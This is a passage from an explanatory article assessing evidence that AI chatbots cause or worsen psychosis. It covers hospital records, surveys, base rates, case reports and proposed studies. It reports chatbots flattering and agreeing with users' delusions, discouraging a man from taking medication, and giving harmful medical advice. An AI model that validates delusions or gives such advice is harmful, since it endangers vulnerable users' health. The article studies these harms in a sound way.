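However, 23 of the study's roughly 40.5 months came after the release. If cases had arrived at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in that period. The remaining gap is hard to explain by chance, but the number of chatbot users also grew during the study. ChatGPT launched the day before the study period began and had 700 million users by July 2025.

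A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If chatbot use had grown steadily from zero throughout the study, the share of all use that fell after the release would be

1 − (17.5 ÷ 40.5)² ≈ 0.81

because use in the first 17.5 months forms a small triangle inside a larger one. Had every hour of chatbot use carried the same risk, whatever the model, 81% of the cases, or about 23 out of 28, would have come after May 2024. The researchers found 24.

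Doctors also became more aware of the problem. By mid-2025, newspapers were reporting on "ChatGPT psychosis", which gave staff a reason to ask patients about chatbots and record the answers. That would have increased the number of recorded cases late in the study even if neither chatbot use nor its risks had changed.

The dates also don't show which model a patient was using. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28, so some of the others may have used a different company's chatbot. By August 2025, people could also use GPT-5. GPT-4o did worse than newer OpenAI models in most of the tests with simulated users and replayed conversations, and those results are better evidence against it than the timing of 24 hospital cases.

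### The Danish records

Since his 2023 editorial, Østergaard has looked for harm from chatbots in the records of psychiatric services in his own region, Central Denmark, which has about 1.4 million residents. With Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, he searched more than ten million clinical notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 about nearly 54,000 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

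The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and discussed any they had judged differently until they agreed.

The study identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The most common problem was worsening delusions, which affected 11 patients. In six cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to injure themselves. Five patients had used chatbots to fixate on counting calories, which worsened their eating disorders. A few other cases involved mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

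These harms differ in how clearly the chatbot contributed to them. A chatbot that agrees with a patient's delusion does something a reference book would not, but one that counts calories for someone with anorexia may be doing what an ordinary calorie-counting app would do, so it is less clear that the chatbot made the illness worse.

According to the notes, 32 patients had also used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive: to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company when they were lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. Psychiatrists have more reason to record that a patient is getting worse than that he finds a chatbot soothing, so we can't conclude from these counts that harm and benefit are about equally common. It is also hard to tell from a note whether a lonely patient was better off afterwards. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard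 says that any use in therapy needs controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments.

Worsened delusions affected about 0.02% of the Danish patients, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. The match could be a coincidence, because the two studies covered different kinds of patient and used different search terms. For example, the Danish search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or Gemini. The total of 38 patients is about 0.07% of the 54,000. OpenAI gave the same percentage for possible signs of psychosis or mania, but as a share of weekly ChatGPT users.

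Psychiatric notes in Denmark seldom mentioned chatbots. Only 126 patients, about one in 430, had notes that did, and surely a larger share had used ChatGPT by the middle of 2025. Staff did not routinely ask about it. Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg", and the low number of mentions supports him, although it can't show how many cases went unrecorded. The number of notes describing possible harm rose clearly over time, which he attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

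Neither study shows that a chatbot caused a patient's decline. The Danish researchers say that the patients might have become worse anyway.

### The wave that never came

Torous treats people with psychosis in Boston. When he read about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists generally aren't seeing people arrive at hospital saying "AI caused this", and that he feels comfortable calling chatbots a very rare catalyst.

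At Vanderbilt, by contrast, clinicians started their study because they had noticed an increase. Both impressions could be reasonable. The Vanderbilt team found 24 cases in the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, or about one a month across a large medical centre. A psychiatrist who saw a twentieth of those patients would meet about one every 20 months, and could fairly say there was no wave even if colleagues who compared notes had good reason to think something new was happening.

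Patients' own accounts on arrival are also weak evidence of whether a chatbot contributed to their illness. A man who believes that a chatbot has revealed his destiny will not tell a doctor that AI made him ill, because he doesn't think he is ill. His family might say so, or the doctor might find out by asking. Torous's remark is evidence that chatbots have not sent large numbers of people to hospital, but it is weaker evidence that they have no effect on the patients already there.

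### Young adults who score high for psychosis risk

Hospital records miss anyone who never sees a psychiatrist. Buck and Maheux (2026) instead studied the general population of young Americans for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. In July 2025 they surveyed people aged 18 to 25 through Prolific and analysed 952 responses.

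Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs or brief hallucinations, and how much distress these caused. Buck and Maheux classed the 267 people (28%) with a distress score of 20 or more as being at elevated risk. Most of them will never have a psychotic illness. At 100 new cases per 100,000 people a year, the top of NIMH's range, about eight of the 952 participants would develop psychosis between the ages of 18 and 25. Even if all eight were in the elevated-risk group, the other 259 people in it would not develop psychosis in those years.

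The elevated-risk and low-risk groups were about equally likely to have ever used generative AI, and 89% of the sample had. Among those users, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group, although their individual sessions were not significantly longer. People at elevated risk were also more likely to see AI as a therapist (46.5% compared with 22.0%) or a friend (50.6% compared with 28.9%). Of the motives in the survey, emotional support correlated most strongly with risk scores (r = 0.33).

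Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about AI based on common types of delusion. In the elevated group, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each one.

| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI is basically a way for the powerful to control everyone else | 30.7% | 14.7% |
| AI can reveal the truth that I am a special, unique, or powerful person | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI helps me make sense of secret messages that were intended only for me | 24.1% | 6.9% |
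| I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |

These percentages are far too high to be rates of delusion. Many people who will never be psychotic suspect that powerful people want to use AI to control the world, and someone could agree that AI had taught them "hidden truths" after using it to read about a declassified spy programme. Agreeing with a survey statement also doesn't show the conviction or preoccupation that Pierre looks for.

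The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, but some of it comes from the questions themselves. One questionnaire covers odd experiences in general and the other covers odd experiences with AI, so the same people would tend to score high on both even if AI had no effect on them. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap.

Careless answers could also widen the gap, because someone who agreed with everything would count as high risk, as a heavy user and as having strange ideas about AI. The researchers removed 44 people who failed an attention check, but some careless respondents may have remained, since 6.9% of the low-risk group said AI helped them with secret messages meant only for them. But people who agreed with everything should also have made the elevated-risk group more likely to call AI a sexual partner, and that group was no more likely than the rest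 to do so (2.9% compared with 3.1%).

The survey questioned people at one point in time, so it can't show whether chatbots strengthen unusual ideas or whether people with unusual ideas talk to chatbots more. It also didn't record the chatbots' replies. A young man who asks whether his neighbours are plotting against him may get reassurance, a suggestion to see a doctor or a list of surveillance techniques. The survey's firmest result is that many young people with distressing odd experiences already treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist, so any effect chatbots have on such ideas, good or bad, could reach a lot of people.

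### How many cases coincidence would produce

At NIMH's rates, between 135,000 and 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop psychosis each year even if chatbots had no effect. Pooled studies allow a narrower estimate.

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, reviewed 177 studies of how many people aged 18 to 64 develop psychosis for the first time. Their pooled rate was 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% interval from 22.0 to 31.7. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* quotes Altman as saying that "almost a billion people" use ChatGPT. For a round billion, the expected number is

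1,000,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000 new cases a year

or about 5,100 every week. The interval for the pooled rate gives 220,000 to 317,000.

The true uncertainty is wider than that. Rates differed as much as tenfold between places, and 140 of the 177 studies were in Europe, while ChatGPT's users are all over the world. The estimate also depends on users' age and sex, because men had a rate 1.44 times that of women and younger people tend to have higher rates than older ones. It leaves out people who were already ill before they used a chatbot, and they could make up many of the cases doctors see.

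Only some of the 266,000 would confide in a chatbot while becoming ill, but the share could be large. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites research by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins around these ages. If 22% of the new cases also used chatbots this way, about 58,500 people a year would be asking for mental health advice in the year they became psychotic. Some would get replies that encouraged their delusions, and even if the chatbot hadn't made them ill, their transcripts would look like evidence that it had.

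The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they caused one extra case for every ten that would have happened anyway, 27,000 more people would become psychotic each year, raising the total from 266,000 to about 293,000. Both totals fall within the range of 220,000 to 317,000, so nobody could detect the extra cases by comparing a worldwide count with the expected number.

At the same rate, if about three in five of the region's residents are aged 18 to 64, roughly 630 of them would have developed psychosis during the 34 months the Danish study covered. The researchers found 11 patients whose delusions chatbots might have worsened, and that count was not limited to new cases. Recorded chatbot harm was therefore a very small part of the region's psychosis, but the true share would no longer be small if staff had noted only one case in ten, which would make the true number about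 110.

### Whether psychosis has become more common

If chatbots caused a lot of psychosis, the number of new cases should have risen since late 2022. But even a real rise would be hard to interpret, as a study from Ontario, Canada, shows. The study covered 12.2 million people aged 14 to 50 and counted diagnoses of schizophrenia and similar disorders, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*.

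The yearly rate among people aged 14 to 20 rose 60%, from 62.5 per 100,000 in 1997 to 99.7 in 2023. Rates fell by about a third to three-fifths among those aged 21 to 50.

Chatbots can't explain most of the rise among teenagers. The comparison starts 25 years before ChatGPT appeared, and the data end in December 2023, 13 months after. Pharmacy Times (2026) quotes a news release in which Daniel Myran, the study's first author, says the cause is unknown and there is probably more than one. He named substance use, including cannabis, stimulants and hallucinogens, as a leading possibility.

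A rise of 60% over 26 years averages about 1.8% a year. If the same trend has continued, the rate for young people in Ontario would be about 5% higher in 2026 than in 2023 even if chatbots had no effect. If later figures show a 10% rise instead, researchers would have to work out how much of the other 5% came from chatbots, how much from drugs, and how much from earlier diagnosis.

Adults over 20 may offer a clearer test because their rates had been falling. If those rates rose after 2023, the earlier trend could not explain the increase, and researchers could check whether it was largest among the people who use chatbots most.

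## Whether chatbots cause psychosis, and whether it is a separate condition

Researchers can't yet tell from population figures whether chatbots have made psychosis more common, so they argue from cases, chat logs and hospital records. They disagree about whether, without a chatbot, the people involved would have stayed well, fallen ill later or less severely, or had the same illness with a delusion about something else.

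### What different researchers believe

The lawyers suing OpenAI say that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but he was discussing people prone to mental illness and added that the idea still needed testing.

The best evidence that a chatbot can make a healthy person ill comes from patients with no psychiatric history. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who had never had a mental illness and did not misuse drugs. About a year before her psychosis, she began confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Within months she was talking to it for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she came to believe he was secretly writing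 them.

She could not have had that particular delusion without a chatbot, but she might have had a different one. She was sleeping badly, caring for a toddler who was often ill, and under pressure to return to a demanding job, and her mother had been treated for depression. Treuer and Incze say the case can't establish a cause.

Other psychiatrists think chatbots mainly worsen illnesses that people already have or were going to develop. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma says a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". Torous similarly calls chatbots a very rare catalyst.

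The Vanderbilt records support them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that 25 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had a history of taking psychiatric drugs, so at least 14 of the 17 in their first psychotic episode had one. Some of the drugs may have been for the episode itself, but many of these patients probably had other mental health problems before their psychosis.

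Some researchers argue that chatbots only supply the content of delusions, as earlier technologies did. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that their enemies controlled them from a distance with an "influencing machine". *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) groups chatbots with earlier technologies that appeared in delusions, such as radio and television, and calls AI psychosis "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology".

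But even they accept that chatbots may be riskier than books or films, because a chatbot can reply and agree with a delusion. Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that people used to have delusions about technology and are now building delusions with it, but say this may only be a stronger form of something old.

Finally, the name that the press popularised may cover several different things. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, think the reported cases probably include at least four kinds:

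- a psychotic illness in which AI only provides the theme
- psychosis that stress related to AI sets off in a vulnerable person
- strong but non-psychotic beliefs that a flattering chatbot reinforces
- a mood disorder, such as mania, with psychotic symptoms that involve AI

If they are right, each of the other views could be correct about some patients. Chatbots could then cause some cases of AI psychosis but not all, just as smoking causes some coughs but not all.

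### Timing and amount of use

Doctors often have to judge whether something causes an illness without running an experiment, as they did with smoking and lung cancer. They first check whether the suspected cause came before the illness.

Pierre told Live Science that the 26-year-old began to believe she could talk to her dead brother only during her night of immersive chatbot use. The delusion therefore seems to have begun after she started using the chatbot that night. But she had already lost a lot of sleep by then, so the illness may have begun before the delusion.

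People described in the Human Line Project's accounts had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months and had symptoms for a median of four months. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the risk may build up over long use. But chatbots are now so common that most people who become psychotic will have started using one beforehand anyway. The two medians also come from different subsets of the accounts, because many people left out one figure or the other.

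If chatbots cause harm, people who use them more should generally be harmed more. The survey by Buck and Maheux offers some evidence of this, since the young adults at elevated risk used chatbots more often. But people who had never used generative AI had about the same average distress score as those who had (13.1 and 13.9), so use alone made no visible difference.

The elevated-risk group's sessions were not significantly longer, which also doesn't fit the idea that long, immersive conversations are the main danger. But only about one user in nine typically had sessions of more than 30 minutes, so the survey could have missed a real effect.

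### Stopping, restarting and other causes

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they may stop the drug to see whether the symptom fades. If the symptom returns when the patient takes the drug again, the evidence that the drug caused it is much stronger.

The 26-year-old's relapse after she went back to ChatGPT looks like such a test, but the changes in her medication and her lost sleep could also explain it. Pierre and colleagues report that this time she also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone.

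Treuer and Incze's patient recovered over several weeks while using her chatbot less, but she also took antipsychotic medication, slept more and had psychotherapy during that time. Good doctors treat every possible cause of an illness at once, so they can't tell which change helped.

Many of the published cases involve other possible causes. The common ones in Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, are earlier mental illness, drug use and lack of sleep. The review describes its material as 35 clinical cases, but some entries in its table are surveys, reviews and opinion articles, so 35 isn't a count of patients.

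Cause and effect are unusually clear in one of its cases. A 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history replaced table salt with sodium bromide after getting wrong medical information from a chatbot. The bromide poisoned him, causing paranoia and hallucinations. The chatbot contributed to his psychosis, but flattery played no part, and few people would call this AI psychosis.

Psychosis often has several causes at once, so finding another cause doesn't rule out the chatbot. Lack of sleep is especially hard to separate from chatbot use. If a man chats at night because he can't sleep, his insomnia is a rival explanation for his illness. But if he stays awake in order to chat, the chatbot may harm him by keeping him from sleeping. A study that adjusted for sleep would then underestimate the chatbot's effect.

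The evidence is strongest for a plausible mechanism. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues and the number game by Batista and Griffiths both suggest how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief, but neither explains the other features of a psychotic illness. Batista and Griffiths point out that their game did not make anyone lose touch with reality.

It is also unclear how much a less agreeable chatbot would help someone who is already deluded. Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that contradicting a delusion often does not work, so a chatbot's agreement can look terrible in a transcript even if disagreement would not have changed the person's mind.

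### When the illness comes first

People who are becoming psychotic often change before anyone realises they are ill. According to Tong and colleagues, most have a period of anxiety, depression and irritability before delusions or hallucinations appear. Many also sleep badly and see less of other people.

Tong and colleagues draw on older research that describes a "search for meaning" at this stage. The person has strange feelings, wants to know why, and may settle on an outside cause, such as an enemy. An isolated person has fewer people to suggest a more ordinary explanation. A chatbot is available all night and will discuss the question for as long as the person likes, so it may attract people who are already becoming ill.

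Before chatbots existed, people in a first episode of psychosis often used search engines to look up things related to their delusions, according to research cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. People who would once have searched Google may now ask ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how much this could mislead researchers. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million develop psychosis in a year, and chatbots have no effect on any of them. Suppose also that 10% of healthy people use chatbots heavily, compared with 30% of those becoming ill, because they are lonely, sleepless and looking for answers.

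| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People who develop psychosis | 300 | 700 |
| People who stay well | 99,900 | 899,100 |
| Rate of psychosis | 0.30% | 0.08% |

Heavy users would have nearly four times the rate of psychosis, although chatbots had harmed nobody.

The same process could explain much of the evidence so far, including why people with distressing unusual experiences use chatbots more often and why first episodes were so common among the Vanderbilt patients. It would also fit the Human Line Project's accounts, in which companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot.

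But it explains only why an ill person is talking to a chatbot, not how the replies affect them. The man in London may have been manic before he opened ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still discouraged him from taking his medication. Illness can lead someone to use chatbots more, and that use can make the illness worse. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how much people used chatbots before their first symptoms, and they can seldom work this out afterwards.

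### The argument over a separate diagnosis

*An Echo Chamber of One*, by Au Yeung and colleagues, sets out the arguments for and against making AI psychosis a diagnosis. Many of the arguments in favour are practical. A recognised condition would remind doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers shared criteria and encourage the development of specific treatments. It might also lead insurers to take patients seriously and put pressure on AI companies. The team compares AI psychosis to gaming disorder, which became better known after diagnostic manuals included it.

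They also argue that the reported cases look different from long-term psychotic illnesses.

| Feature | In established psychotic illness | In reported chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | A defining symptom | Rarely reported |
| Disorganised thinking | Speech may become incoherent | Not prominent, though some people write long, rambling texts with the chatbot |
| Social life | Interest in other people may fade | The person withdraws from people but is intensely engaged with the chatbot |
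| Control | The person may feel that an outside force controls their thoughts | The person willingly lets the chatbot make decisions |

These differences are weak evidence for a new condition. Au Yeung and colleagues drew the patterns from press stories, case reports and some of their own clinical impressions, and did not test the patterns on a separate group of patients. Journalists may also prefer stories about people who fall in love with a chatbot or think they have made a great discovery. Treuer and Incze's patient had much more familiar symptoms. She thought she was under surveillance and that the chatbot knew her thoughts.

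One argument against a separate diagnosis is that existing categories may already cover these cases. Some may fit acute and transient psychotic disorder, a psychosis that starts suddenly and soon passes, and others may be relapses of an earlier illness. Doctors already record stresses that contributed to an episode, and could record chatbot use in the same way.

A new diagnosis could also do harm by suggesting a cause that nobody has proved, adding to the stigma of mental illness, and drawing attention away from patients whose chatbot use worsens an eating disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. And a diagnosis can change the people who receive it. Someone who reads about AI psychosis online, or hears about it from a chatbot, may start to interpret their own experiences that way.

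For now, the arguments against calling it a separate condition are stronger. Doctors can ask patients about chatbots, and researchers can agree on a working definition, without declaring a new illness. Au Yeung and colleagues don't take a side, but they recommend both steps and say the debate "must not become a reason for delay".

### What depends on the name and the cause

Researchers use several names, which differ in how strongly they imply that AI is the cause. Sarma and Pierre prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which implies only that the two occur together. Au Yeung and colleagues also use it, rather than the narrower "AI-associated delusions". Tong and colleagues use "AI-induced psychosis" but insist that they don't mean "induced" causally, which seems likely to confuse readers.

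The choice of term also affects who counts as a case. Augustin and colleagues reserve "AI-associated delusions" for lasting false beliefs that a person builds up with an AI. The woman who thought her husband was writing the chatbot's messages might not qualify, because nothing in her case report shows that the chatbot supported the idea. A study of "AI-associated psychosis" would probably include her.

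For treatment, what causes the illness matters more than what it is called. Torous's examples suggest that using a chatbot less may help a patient whose illness it is making worse, but not one whose delusion is merely about it, and that a lonely patient could lose some comfort. Doctors can't always tell the first two cases apart, so Au Yeung and colleagues suggest asking patients about night-time use, attachment to the chatbot and what happens when they go without it. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that also covers whether people trust a chatbot over human experts.

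The cause also matters in court. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if chatbots only supplied the content of delusions. It could still be liable if they worsened existing illnesses, because US courts can generally hold a defendant responsible for aggravating a condition. A new diagnosis might make a claim sound more credible, but the person suing would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to their own illness.

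Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure records of conversations could help investigators after a serious incident, much as a flight recorder does after a crash. They acknowledge that these records would create serious privacy problems.

### Studies that could settle the question

An experiment that encouraged delusions would be unethical, but researchers could follow people over time, recording their chatbot use, sleep and symptoms before anyone becomes ill. If heavy use predicted later psychosis even among people who started with the same symptoms, it would be less likely that emerging psychosis had caused the heavy use.

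Because psychosis is so rare, such a study would have to be very large or recruit people at high risk. If researchers recruited 500 high-risk people and 10% of them (an invented figure) became psychotic within a year, the study would have 50 cases. It could then show whether chatbots harm vulnerable people, but not whether they make people with no known vulnerability ill.

In August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to set up long-term studies and registries of cases. Sarma says his team at the University of California, San Francisco, is now inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs for a study, which López González reported would be a joint project with Stanford University. The team will compare these logs with what it knows about the patients' mental health, which could show whether a patient's symptoms began before the chatbot started encouraging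 them. But everyone in the study is already a patient, so it can't show how many people use chatbots just as heavily and stay well.

Changes to the chatbots themselves offer another test. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to track harm over time and relate it to model releases and updates. When a company makes its chatbot more or less flattering, researchers could compare its users with those of a chatbot that did not change:

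effect = (rate after − rate before, where the model changed) − (rate after − rate before, where it did not)

Suppose that signs of psychosis rose from 70 to 90 per 100,000 users after an update made a chatbot more flattering, and from 70 to 75 among users of another chatbot. The update's estimated effect would be 20 − 5, or 15 per 100,000. Subtracting the second rise removes the effect of changes that reached both groups, such as more press coverage.

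Companies could get even better evidence when they test a new version on a random sample of users before releasing it to everyone. They could check whether signs of psychosis are more common in that sample than among other users, without giving anyone a chatbot designed to cause harm. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison for GPT-4o or any later model.

If cases rose after an update, researchers still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had caused extra cases or only made people ill sooner. If it had only made them ill sooner, the number of new cases should later fall below its usual level, because some of the people who would have become ill then would already be ill. Researchers would need medical records covering months or years to see this, since a person's messages can't show when they would otherwise have become ill.

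Doctors could also run a randomised trial that reduces a possible harm. They could give all patients with psychosis their usual treatment and help a random half use chatbots less or switch to a less flattering one. If those patients recovered faster or relapsed less than the others, chatbot use was probably making their illness worse. The trial would not show whether chatbot use had started the illness.
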